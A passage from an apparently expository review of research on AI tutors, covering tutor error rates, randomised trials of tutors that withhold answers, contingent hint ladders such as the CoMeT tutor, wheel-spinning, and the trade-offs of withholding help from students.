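Giving the model the correct answer does not prevent all errors. GPT-4 made errors in 7% of its messages about the statistics exam, even though it had the instructors' solutions and marking guidelines. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate mistakes in students' maths even when they were given the solution.

*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could tell if a step in a logic proof was the best one, valid but less direct, or wrong. Results varied greatly between models, and adding more of the expert solution changed them very little. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of wrong steps. Llama 3.3 accepted only 6%, but it rejected 91% of the valid steps that were less direct. When a model reviewed earlier feedback, it often repeated its mistakes.

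The test was harsh because each model also played the student, so it had to find errors it had just made itself. Newer models may do better. But the test also showed that supplying solutions is risky, because feedback often steered students back to the expert's method when their own was valid.

Yasir and colleagues recommend having a rule-based program judge the student's step and an LLM handle the conversation. For the farmer's field, the program could try a field 60 feet long and 70 feet deep, which needs 60 + 70 + 70 = 200 feet of fence. The student's 2x + 2y gives 260, so the program would flag the equation as wrong before the tutor replied. The tutor would still have to ask what x and y stand for, or it might reject a correct equation from a student who swapped them. In Scratch, existing tools can analyse the blocks directly, so a tutor needn't rely on a picture of the screen.

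Law and history have no such calculator, but developers can tell the model to base its claims on the available evidence and check its reasoning. In a test with 200 college students, Liu and colleagues found that a package including instructions like these cut the share of conversations with incorrect content from 10.3% to 2.1%. However, the students were playing a role, and a language model counted the conversations with incorrect content.

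A person can also approve each message so that errors are corrected before the student sees them. In the LearnLM study, a tutor corrected a draft about the highest common factor of 6 and 9 by changing a 2 to a 3. But this takes up a tutor's time throughout the session. Setting up and checking the Australian law chatbot took so much work that the researchers questioned its value for busy teachers.

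An easier option is for a teacher to read some of the conversations soon afterwards, starting with those where a student objected. In the Scratch lesson, about 4% of the children's messages corrected the tutor, including on its tone or pace. But a student won't object when the tutor has just praised their wrong answer, so the teacher should also read some conversations that seemed to go well.

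## Do AI tutors that hold back answers teach more?

Even an AI tutor that never makes a mistake can do a student's thinking for them, so many developers instruct their tutors to give hints or ask questions instead of giving the answer. This seems to prevent the harm a chatbot can do by answering freely. It is much less certain that students learn more this way than by practising without AI, and almost no trial has tested withholding answers by itself.

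### An open chatbot and a tutor that gave hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a trial of two AI tutors at a large high school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11, in about fifty maths classes. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

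The trial had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their textbooks and notes, or to also use either an open chatbot much like ChatGPT or an AI tutor that gave hints.

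Students without AI got 28% of the marks in practice and 32% in an exam on similar problems straight afterwards, according to the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The open chatbot raised practice scores by 14 percentage points (48%) but lowered exam scores by 5 points (17%). The hint tutor raised practice scores by 36 points (127%), to nearly two-thirds of the marks, but in the exam, which students took without the tutor, their scores were almost the same as those of students who had practised without AI.

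The open chatbot's effect on the exam was about −0.2 SD, and the hint tutor's was about −0.01 SD (margin of error roughly −0.11 to +0.08). The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from the hints but not a small one.

The open chatbot could have harmed students by misleading them or by letting them copy. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no sign that its reasoning errors on a practice problem carried over to the matching exam problem. During practice, its arithmetic errors lowered students' marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Both results suggest that students were copying, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" Models from 2026 would get far more of these problems right, which would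 make copying more rewarding.

The hint tutor differed from the open chatbot in more ways than holding back solutions. Its prompt also contained the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, the teachers' advice on how to respond to them, and an instruction to ask for the student's work before helping. The open chatbot's prompt had none of this. Given the evidence of copying, the rule against giving answers is the most likely reason the hint tutor did no harm, but the trial didn't test that rule separately from the other differences.

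It is also unclear why the hint tutor didn't help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. The chat logs don't fit that explanation very well. Students sent the hint tutor more messages than the open chatbot and spent 13% longer with it, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. Perhaps the hints gave away too much. The prompt allowed a hint to include the next step, and a student who keeps asking for the next step can finish a problem without planning a solution. The students without AI also had a decent way to learn, since they were practising the right problems with their notes open.

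Students misjudged how both tutors had affected them. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam.

### Tutors that step in after a mistake

Students in the Turkish trial had to open a chat and ask for help. In three later trials, the tutor responded whenever a student got something wrong.

In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, about 100 of the 400 adults had a Socratic tutor that held back the answer for up to six replies and then gave it. The researchers had predicted that this tutor would take longer than written explanations and teach no more, but it had an advantage of 0.24 SD.

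That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the true effect could range from almost nothing to nearly half an SD. It also applied only to the skills people had practised. People with the Socratic tutor did no better than the others on a problem like the farmer's field, or on a harder one that combined several skills. But they found the session more interesting and less frustrating than people who read explanations did, even though it took longer.

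Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a much larger trial in schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, in March 2026. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 spent a maths lesson on NUMI, a practice website with short videos, exercises and immediate feedback. The website randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor, while the others saw a worked solution after each mistake. The tutor responded to a pupil's first mistake with a step-by-step walkthrough, and to later mistakes with either another walkthrough or the solution. Pupils with the tutor could sometimes also press a button for help starting a problem, and the tutor then asked them to choose between the correct first step and a plausible misconception.

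The website also assigned pupils at random to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. The rule stops pupils from skipping ahead after a mistake. Getting one answer from somebody else doesn't help them for long either, because they still have to solve the next question.

About a week later, the pupils took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they hadn't. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor got the question from the first exercise right, compared with 37.0% of those without. The tutor made almost no difference to how pupils did on the matching question from the other topic, as expected if the practice caused the gain.

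That is an effect of about 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance (p = 0.065). It is still notable because practising the exercise without the tutor or the rule had raised scores on it by only about 4 points. Among pupils who could move on freely, the AI tutor made almost no difference. The website was slow on some days that week, which probably reduced the tutor's effect more than that of the worked solutions. The tutor's effects tended to look better when pupils waited less.

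*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on the LearnLM trial, which took place in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils used Eedi, a maths website that divides each topic into short units. If a pupil in the comparison group got the first question of a unit wrong, the website showed a prewritten hint about that mistake. Pupils in the tutoring group entered a chat instead. For each chat, the website randomly selected whether a human tutor would write the replies or check and send LearnLM's drafts.

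The most useful measure is how pupils did on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the last one. They got it right 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over hints is fairly secure, but its advantage over human tutors is less so, as the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

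LearnLM was instructed to ask Socratic questions and not reveal the answer, but the human tutors who supervised it often made it less persistent. They changed about a quarter of its messages, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described how LearnLM would ask pupils to "dig a little deeper" when they had already got the answer and wanted to leave. The trial therefore supports Socratic questions when a teacher can cut them short, and LearnLM might have done worse without supervision.

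### Whole lessons and whole courses

The most favourable result comes from a Harvard physics course, where Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of mostly listening. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that the students with the tutor learned more in less time and felt more engaged and motivated. This is impressive because active learning is a demanding comparison. But students with a private tutor can also go at their own speed, repeat a step or ask a question without a class listening, so the gains may not come from holding back answers.

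*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that University of Maryland students became less engaged and got lower grades in classes that added an AI assistant. The university had built the assistant and was considering giving it to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked Jing Liu, who directs an education research centre there, to test it first. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The subjects ranged from English and maths to biology and social science.

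The trial included only thirty professors, so a few unusual classes could have affected the result. It compared having the assistant with not having it, so it can't show whether a stricter or more generous version would have done better. The University of Maryland had earlier tried "virtual study assistants" that gave course-specific help in a few dozen classes, according to its *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. If the trial used the same kind of tool, as seems likely, tying an assistant to the course material isn't enough to make it useful.

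Liu released the results alongside a more hopeful but non-randomised study of Goblins, a maths tutor for schools. News reports in 2026 also described a successful AI tutor for the programming language Python. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes the gain as equal to six to nine months of schooling. The study behind these reports, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei through a five-month course in 2025.

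All the students used the same chatbot, which the researchers had instructed not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. One group worked through practice problems in a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose each problem from four levels of difficulty. It estimated how well the student had started the module, how far they could get and how fast they were learning, based partly on how many serious attempts they needed and the quality of their conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the first problem of the best one.

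Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on a written final exam, taken in person without AI. This is good evidence for choosing problems carefully, and the course was long for this kind of research. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 31 of 44 studies of learning performance lasted eight weeks or less. But the study didn't test whether withholding answers helps, because the chatbot withheld them from both groups.

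Part of the gain may come from more practice. Students with the adaptive sequence spent about an hour on each module, at least twice as long as the others, and the researchers' analysis suggests that greater engagement produced the gain. According to The Hechinger Report, students new to Python benefited more than those with some experience, who did just as well with the fixed sequence. The figure of six to nine months deserves little weight, since Chung told the outlet that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

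### How the trials compare

The table gives the main result for each tutor on the test or grade that best reflects what students could do afterwards.

| Tutor | Students | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Nearly 1,000 in the whole trial, Turkish high school | Textbook and notes | Unaided exam, same session | 17% lower, about −0.2 SD |
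| Hint tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Same trial | Textbook and notes | Unaided exam, same session | No difference, about −0.01 SD |
| Physics tutor (Kestin and colleagues) | Harvard undergraduates | Active-learning class | Learning gains | Larger gains in less time |
| LearnLM with human supervision (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | 165, aged 13 to 15 | Human tutor alone | First question of next unit | 66.2% against 60.7%, uncertain |
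| NUMI tutor with mastery rule (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | Over 6,000 in the whole trial, grades 6 to 8 | Worked solutions with mastery rule | Class test a week later | 40.2% against 37.0%, about +0.06 SD, uncertain |
| Socratic tutor (Asher and colleagues) | 400 adults in the whole experiment | Written explanations | Test minutes later | +0.24 SD on practised skills |
| Maryland assistant (Barshay) | Classes of 30 professors | Same courses without it | Course grades | Lower |
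| Python tutor with adaptive problems (Chung and colleagues) | 770, Taipei high schools | Same chatbot, fixed problems | Unaided final exam | +0.15 SD |

### Why the results differ

A small benefit would be compatible with three of these results. The NUMI trial found a gain of 0.06 SD. The Turkish trial found no gain from its hint tutor, but 0.06 SD lies within that trial's margin of error, and within the range for the Socratic tutor as well. The harm from the open chatbot and the poor results at Maryland need another explanation.

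A tutor's measured advantage depends heavily on what the comparison group did. The same LearnLM sessions were 10 points better than a prewritten hint and 5.5 points better than a human tutor. In the fencing experiment, people with the Socratic tutor got 54% of the marks on the practised skills. People who read the general explanation got 48%, those who also read about their own error got 42%, and those who saw only the correct equation got 41%. The tutor's advantage therefore ranged from 6 to 13 points. A company could make its tutor look good by comparing it with a weak alternative. Kestin's tutor beat a strong alternative, which makes that result hard to dismiss.

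The groups also differed in how long they practised. The Socratic tutor and the adaptive Python sequence produced two of the clearer gains, but both took students about twice as long. In the Turkish and NUMI trials, lesson time was limited, so time with the tutor left less for other problems. NUMI's tutor slowed pupils enough that fewer reached the later questions. The physics tutor is again an exception, since its students learned more in less time.

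The tutors also differed in whether students had to try a problem before getting help. The Socratic tutor and LearnLM began only after a student had submitted an answer. Students using the open chatbot in Turkey could ask for the solution without trying the problem first. In Akgun and Toker's study, statistics students also did better when they had to try first.

A German experiment seems to point the other way. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the students prepared for an economics exam in a laboratory, and the tutor ran on GPT-4. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who first had to read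 on their own.

Reading alone differs from trying a problem, though. A student who misunderstands the second page of a chapter and can't ask about it may get little from the rest, while a student who fails at a problem at least finds out what they can't do. The result is therefore a good argument against making students wait for help with a text, but it doesn't show that they should see the solution to a problem before they try it.

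Tutors that step in unasked may also do better because they reach students who wouldn't have asked for help. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, pupils usually didn't turn to it in sessions where they made mistakes. Asher and colleagues conclude that tutors should be built into feedback rather than offered in a chat box at the side of the page. This advice is sensible, but it rests on comparing trials that differed in age group and subject, among other things. None of the trials in the table compared a tutor that stepped in with the same tutor available only on request.

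Asher and colleagues think their tutor worked because people ended up solving the problem themselves. It guided them to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Compared with an unresolved error, each error resolved this way was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the practised skills, and each problem solved at the first attempt with a score 0.70 SD higher. These are correlations, and people who already understood more were probably easier to guide.

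The NUMI tutor had a similar effect on how pupils recovered from mistakes. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right after an error. They needed about one attempt fewer to reach a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. This comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the tutor also affected which pupils made mistakes.

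A correct answer during practice doesn't guarantee that a student has learned anything. When used without the AI tutor, NUMI's mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three answers in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. The Turkish hint tutor more than doubled practice marks without improving exam marks.

The timing of the tests is another reason for caution. The exams in Turkey and the fencing test came straight after practice, but a benefit may appear only later, as it did in the decimals study. The Turkish hint tutor might have looked better after a week, although nobody checked, and the Socratic tutor's advantage might have grown or vanished. LearnLM's test was the next unit the pupil worked on. The NUMI trial is the most informative on this point because it tested pupils a week later, but its test had only four questions and could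 easily miss a modest effect.

Most of these tests also stayed close to what students had practised. They are a fair way to find out whether a lesson worked, but they can't show whether students who have to work out answers for themselves get better at solving unfamiliar problems, which is one of the main reasons for holding back answers.

### What a trial of withholding would look like

None of these trials compared two versions of the same tutor that differed only in whether they could reveal the answer. Most compared a group that got a whole product with a group that didn't. The Turkish trial came close, but its hint tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice. NUMI's comparison group saw worked solutions, but the AI group saw some too.

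Asher and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their experiment. Their Socratic tutor withheld the answer, but it also made people try again, broke the problem into smaller questions, responded to each person's error and used an encouraging tone. People in the other groups moved on to the next problem without a second try. They might have done just as well if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice.

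The same difficulty arises with Tutor CoPilot, an AI that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, students whose tutors had these suggestions were more likely to master maths topics, and the tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The weakest tutors' students gained most. This fits the idea that holding back answers helps, but the extra guiding questions could have produced the gain on their own.

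A direct test could take students who write 2x + 2y = 200 for the farmer's field and split them into two groups. In both groups, the tutor would have the solution, step in after the mistake and write in the same tone. In one group, it would show x + 2y = 200 straight away, ask the student to explain why there is only one x, and set a similar problem. In the other, it would ask questions until the student corrected the equation. Both groups would practise for the same length of time and take a test without the tutor a week later. The test would include some problems unlike those they had practised.

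A third group could answer questions a teacher wrote in advance for common errors. Asher and colleagues point out that nobody has shown this kind of help needs an LLM. Their LLM cost about 12 cents per person, which is cheap compared with a human tutor but adds up over millions of students and many sessions.

They expect guided questions to teach more in the same amount of time when students have many gaps in their knowledge but can still answer the smaller questions. They expect ordinary feedback to be enough, and probably quicker, for students who could solve the problem without help. They think neither questions nor explanations of the error will help much when even the smaller questions are too hard, and that the student should first learn the skills the problem depends on.

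## When should a tutor stop asking questions and start helping?

A guiding question works only if the student can answer it, so a tutor that starts by asking questions needs a rule for when to stop. Long before LLMs existed, researchers who studied human tutors advised giving more help after a student fails and less after a student succeeds.

### More help after failure, less after success

The rule is associated with the psychologist David Wood. In 1976 he, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helps children do a task they can't yet do alone. In 1999 he and Heather Wood applied the rule to computer tutoring. Researchers call this approach contingent support because the help depends on what the student has just done. Fading is the part of the rule that reduces help once a student can manage with less.

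In the farmer's field problem, the tutor asks the student who wrote 2x + 2y = 200 which sides need a fence, and the student says all four. Because that answer is wrong, the tutor gives a more specific hint by pointing out the river. If the student then corrects the equation, the tutor stops explaining and offers no hint at the start of the next problem.

Many rule-based tutors use a simpler version, the hint ladder, like the list of hints for the farmer's field in the first section. The last hint, called the "bottom-out" hint, gives the answer to the step. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that recommend keeping this hint available so that a stuck student can always get past the step. Only some of the older programs also reduced their help as the student progressed. One called QUADRATIC gave one level less help after a correct move and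 one level more when the student asked again.

Most LLM tutors don't increase or reduce their help, because their developers choose one level in advance. It's unclear whether this hurts students much. Hou and colleagues cite a 2015 classroom study in which support closely adapted to students' understanding improved achievement only when teachers gave help infrequently.

### Students who click through and students who never ask

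When the last hint gives the answer, some students keep requesting hints just to reach it, which researchers call gaming the system. A mastery rule like NUMI's makes gaming less rewarding.

Some pupils in the study by Feng and colleagues went straight to the answer and used it to find their own mistakes, so going straight to the answer isn't always a way to avoid work. A tutor can't tell from clicks alone whether a student is checking their work or copying, but the student's next attempt might show which.

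Students who never ask are harder to notice. In the same study, the app displayed a solution 140 times, but pupils asked only 12 follow-up questions. One pupil said she gave up on problems that were too hard because she wasn't used to typing out her question again. The students who most need help are often the least able to recognise and describe what they need, according to Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*.

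They tried to solve this with their own tutor by having it watch students work. In an online experiment, 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper under a phone camera, and one version of the tutor could see the page and offer help without being asked. People found these offers supportive, and about a third wanted them more often. But on a test taken without the tutor, scores didn't differ detectably between this version and two others that waited for a question.

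A tutor that can speak at any time may speak too much. In *MetaCLASS*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) asked nine open models to choose a tutor's next move in maths conversations that GPT-5.1 had generated from teaching plans. Under those plans, the tutor should have said nothing in 41.7% of turns, but the models chose silence in only 6.6% of those turns. This shows that the models often departed from the plans, but not that interrupting harms students.

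### Practising without getting anywhere

In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong introduced the term "wheel-spinning" for long practice without mastery. A common way to detect it is to define mastery as three correct answers in a row and flag any student who hasn't reached it after ten problems, though both numbers are conventions. This method flags both a student who keeps getting two right and then one wrong and a student who gets all ten wrong, although they need different help.

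Ten problems is also a long time to wait, and researchers have tried to predict wheel-spinning from a student's first few attempts. An LLM tutor can look for a smaller version of it within a single problem by counting how many messages in a row show that the student is stuck.

### What happened when chemistry students stayed stuck

Ahtisham and colleagues analysed 1,260 sessions from their chemistry tutor, which students at an American university used to plan solutions to eight problems. They counted a student's message as an impasse if it contained an error, was too vague, expressed doubt or asked for help, and found 6,630 such messages. An LLM did most of the labelling, after the researchers checked its labels against human judgements. They counted the student as having recovered if their next message was completely correct.

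Students recovered after 39.7% of first stuck messages, 32.6% of second ones, 26.2% of third ones and 18.8% of those from the sixth on. After the researchers adjusted for the type of impasse, the stage of the problem and the tutor's reply, each additional stuck message was associated with 12.7% lower odds of recovery.

Odds are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering, so this is not a drop of 12.7 percentage points. Suppose a student starts with a 40% chance of recovering and stays stuck for four more turns:

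odds at the start = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667

odds four turns later = 0.667 × 0.873⁴ = 0.387

chance four turns later = 0.387 ÷ (1 + 0.387) ≈ 28%

One extra turn lowers the chance only from 40% to about 37%, so a tutor doesn't need to step in immediately after a single wrong answer.

The tutor's questions seemed to become less useful the longer a student was stuck. At the first sign of trouble, students were about 20 percentage points more likely to recover if the tutor's reply included one of its scripted questions. By the fourth stuck turn, the difference was 3 points. The advantage of replies that addressed the student's error grew from 5 points to 12.

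After a scripted question had failed, students recovered in 28.1% of 299 cases when the tutor asked another scripted question, and in 39.8% of 88 cases when it addressed the error instead. The researchers compared each rate with recovery after a first question, but didn't compare the two rates with each other. The observed difference is about 12 percentage points. If the cases were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 23 points.

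In a fifth of the sessions, the student left within ten messages without reaching the calculation. These students spent most of their time on questions about which concepts the problem involved. Even when they were planning a strategy, their next message went back to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% for students who reached the calculation. The tutor had instructions to give increasingly specific hints, but sometimes it kept asking questions instead.

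All these figures are associations, because nobody randomly assigned students to stay stuck or to get a particular reply. Recovery could fall from turn to turn even if being stuck did no harm. For example, if 50 of 100 stuck students always have a 60% chance of recovering on the next turn and the other 50 always have a 20% chance, 40 students recover on the first turn. Most of those who remain are from the weaker half, so only 33% of the students still stuck recover on the second turn and 28% on the third. These rates are close to those in the chemistry course.

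The comparison of replies has a similar problem. The tutor could address an error only if the student had made one, and a student who attempts an answer may be closer to the solution than one who writes "idk". Recovery also isn't the same as learning, and it is an unfair measure of some replies, because a student who answers "yes" to "Does that make sense?" can't count as recovered even if they do understand.

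A tutor can still treat a long impasse as a warning. Whatever the cause, a student who has been stuck for three turns probably won't recover on the next one, and asking another question of the same kind has often failed to help. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest moving from questions to feedback on the error, and then to worked steps if necessary, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs a randomised trial.

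### CoMeT, a tutor that raises and lowers its help

CoMeT, the programming tutor that Hou and colleagues built, moves up and down a ladder like this. Its developers first list each task's decision points, which are the decisions the task depends on. In one task, students write a program for bus fares. Peak travel is "before 9am", so one decision point is whether the program treats exactly 9:00 as peak or off-peak.

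CoMeT has three levels of help for each decision, which the researchers call rungs:

- Rung 1 names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
- Rung 2 asks the same question with a specific hint.
- Rung 3 works through a similar decision in a smaller problem and asks the student to apply the reasoning to their own.

It starts on rung 1. Each time the student does something that calls for a reply, it goes through these steps:

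1. It crosses off any decisions the student has settled.
2. If the student made use of the last help, it returns to rung 1 (fade).
3. If the student has asked something it can simply answer, it answers and stays on the same rung. It then waits for the student's next move.
4. Otherwise, it picks the decision the student asked about, or the next open one.
5. If it hasn't used all three rungs, it gives the help on the current rung and moves up one (escalate).
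6. If it has used them all, it makes that one decision for the student, explains why, and crosses it off (concede).

It repeats this until no decisions are left. The table follows an invented student through the bus-fare task, with two decisions open: how to treat 9:00 and what passengers aged exactly 13 or 60 should pay.

| What the student does | Still open | Rung | What CoMeT does |
|---|---|---|---|
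| Asks it to write the program | 9:00, ages | 1 | Says it first needs to know how to treat 9:00, and points to the words "before 9am" |
| Tells it to get on with it | 9:00, ages | 2 | Asks whether 9:00 is itself before 9 |
| Asks what a stored-value card is | 9:00, ages | Stays ready for 3 | Explains |
| Doesn't know about 9:00 | 9:00, ages | 3 | Describes a shop with free delivery above $50, where a $50 order still pays, and asks what that means for 9:00 |
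| Decides that 9:00 is off-peak | Ages | Back to 1 | Asks about passengers who are exactly 13 or 60 |
| Can't settle the ages after this and two more rounds of help | None | 2, 3, then concede | Charges the adult fare at 13 and the senior fare at 60, explains why, and writes the code |

The student who demanded the program still had to decide about 9:00, but that hard decision didn't leave them stuck for the rest of the task. The paper describes CoMeT conceding after three rounds of help, although some of the printed prompts have it concede after two.

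Fading, or withdrawing help, is the least certain step because CoMeT has to judge whether the student used the help. It first checks the student's words or code for patterns that show a decision is settled. If this check is inconclusive, it uses an LLM to get a one-word verdict. If the verdict is unclear, it counts a long enough message as success.

### How CoMeT compared with two simpler tutors

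The researchers tested CoMeT with 131 adults, most in their early twenties. Each person did three Python tasks, one with CoMeT and one with each of two other tutors, and the researchers randomised the order of the tutors. The second tutor answered questions and wrote code on request. The third only asked questions, unless an emergency rule applied. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

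| Measure | CoMeT | Answering tutor | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on how to solve the task (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.95 | 3.27 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Student messages per task | 16.8 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Tasks in which the program detected distress | 8.4% | 0.8% | 16.0% |

People reported thinking about as hard with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, but CoMeT frustrated them less. The advantage is modest, though. When asked at the end which tutor had been the most frustrating, 40 people named CoMeT and 40 named the question-only tutor.

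CoMeT also wrote more code than the tutor that answered everything, usually after the student had made a decision. Hou and colleagues report that CoMeT gave the full answer in 6% of tasks, compared with 16% for the question-only tutor. But these figures count only uses of the emergency rule, which gave students help if they said they were giving up or had made no progress for several rounds. CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did.

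The study didn't test learning, so it can't show whether people remembered anything or could write a similar program alone. People said they understood their solutions better with CoMeT than with the question-only tutor, but there was no reliable difference between CoMeT and the answering tutor. The analysis included only the 131 people who finished all three tasks, out of 162 who started, so it can't show whether CoMeT would keep more students from quitting, which is one of the main reasons to want a tutor like this.

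Wood's rule assumes that students answer the tutor's question, but of the 515 times in the logs that the researchers examined where CoMeT reduced its help, only 282 followed an answer. Often the student had just pasted in a new plan or program. Whether a student's reply was about the right decision mattered more than how much it explained. CoMeT later had to concede 29% of the decisions still open when the reply was about the right decision, compared with 40% when it wasn't.

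This suggests that a tutor shouldn't treat a long message as a sign of understanding. A concession isn't a good measure either, because a student who writes "it's fine" and stops asking for help may give CoMeT no reason to concede anything, whether or not they understand.

### What withholding costs

Students may also stop using a tutor that never gives them direct help. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 programming students a tutor with a switch that turned off its guardrails. Half used the switch at least once in three tasks, and 14% used it in all three. The researchers had told students about the switch. The tutor also couldn't see the text of the problem with its guardrails on, so some students may have wanted a better-informed tutor more than a finished answer.

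In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) separately varied how the tutor helped and whether it could see the student's work. They randomly assigned 132 students on a Python course to one of four tutors. Two asked only questions and two gave brief explanations, and one of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. None of them was supposed to give complete solutions.

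Students rated the question-only tutor that could see their code as the least helpful for finishing the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5. The other three tutors scored between 4.1 and 4.3. Some students with question-only tutors complained that the tutor was "super rigid" or answered their questions with more questions. Perhaps the questions were more irritating when the tutor could obviously see the mistake.

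Of the students with that tutor, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. Just after the tasks, 48% could fully explain a bug they had fixed, compared with 67% of those whose tutor saw their code and gave explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that questions reduced understanding. But it also provides no evidence that the extra annoyance improved learning, and it shows that a tutor can explain without handing over the solution.

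Students can easily leave a Socratic tutor when a general-purpose chatbot is free. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a Socratic chatbot that an instructor built for a course of about fifteen students. The instructor thought it was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, since they could get it from another model "two browser tabs away". Younger pupils may not have an alternative, but they can still refuse to take part. Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which pupils preparing to write were given an AI that only asked questions. The pupils at first did the minimum, then refused to use it.

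People often prefer easier practice that teaches them less, so students' dislike of a tutor doesn't prove that it teaches badly. But a student who leaves the tutor for an unrestricted chatbot may get the whole solution when one more hint would have been enough.

More students might stay with a tutor if they knew its questions would end. One instructor quoted in *Relying on LLMs* (2026) suggested that the tutor say at the start that it will guide the student's thinking and provide the correct solution at the end. Some students may then wait for the solution, so the tutor should ask for a real attempt before giving it.

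### When to help straight away

In some cases, a tutor shouldn't start with questions, most clearly when the student is missing a fact. A student can work out that a river replaces one side of a fence, but not that Python writes "not equal to" as "!=". Asking about a convention only makes the student guess, so the tutor should just tell them unless they have learned it before. Most of the instructors in *Relying on LLMs* also saw no need for guardrails when students were looking up information.

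A tutor should also stop asking questions and help when a diagram doesn't load, a question has a typing error or a student can't find the right button, because these difficulties teach nothing about the subject. Some people using CoMeT had to ask where the code editor was. In Feng and colleagues' study, the app solved question 4 for a pupil who had photographed question 5. The tutor should fix such problems itself if it can. If it can't, it should tell the student that they aren't at fault and suggest another exercise.

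Students with access needs shouldn't have to fail before they get support. A blind student may need a description of the farmer's field, and one who is still learning English may need the question in simpler words. Such help lets them start on the problem without solving it for them. Teachers should decide whether to allow support that would replace the skill being taught, such as reading a text aloud in a reading lesson.

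A distressed student also needs help more than another question. Under CoMeT's emergency rule, the tutor stops questioning and helps with the current decision when a student says they are giving up, and after fewer rounds than usual if it detects distress. Some students will pretend to be upset to get the answer, and Hou and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish real from feigned distress in their logs. Being fooled does little harm, since the tutor can set a similar problem once the student has calmed down. If a student writes that they are in danger or might hurt themselves, the tutor should stop the lesson and direct them to someone who can help.

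Finally, some people just want a task done. A shop manager who needs a spreadsheet formula before a meeting hasn't asked to be taught, and a tutor can check this with one question. The decision is harder with homework, because a tired pupil may also just want it done, but the teacher set it for practice. The tutor can offer to help more now and postpone some of the practice. Feng and colleagues' app offered pupils similar problems 93 times. Pupils opened only 8 of these offers during homework, but some wanted the app to save difficult problems for the weekend.

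## Does a student who keeps using the tutor learn more?

A tutor can't teach students who stop using it, so developers have good reason to track use. Their engagement metrics, such as minutes, messages, return visits or ratings, don't measure learning. Developers get these figures every day with almost no effort, while testing students without the tutor takes planning and weeks of waiting. Good evidence about learning is also rare. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), from Accelerate, a nonprofit that commissions evaluations, cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Only twenty gave strong evidence that a tool had changed what students learned.

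### The tutor that pupils rarely used

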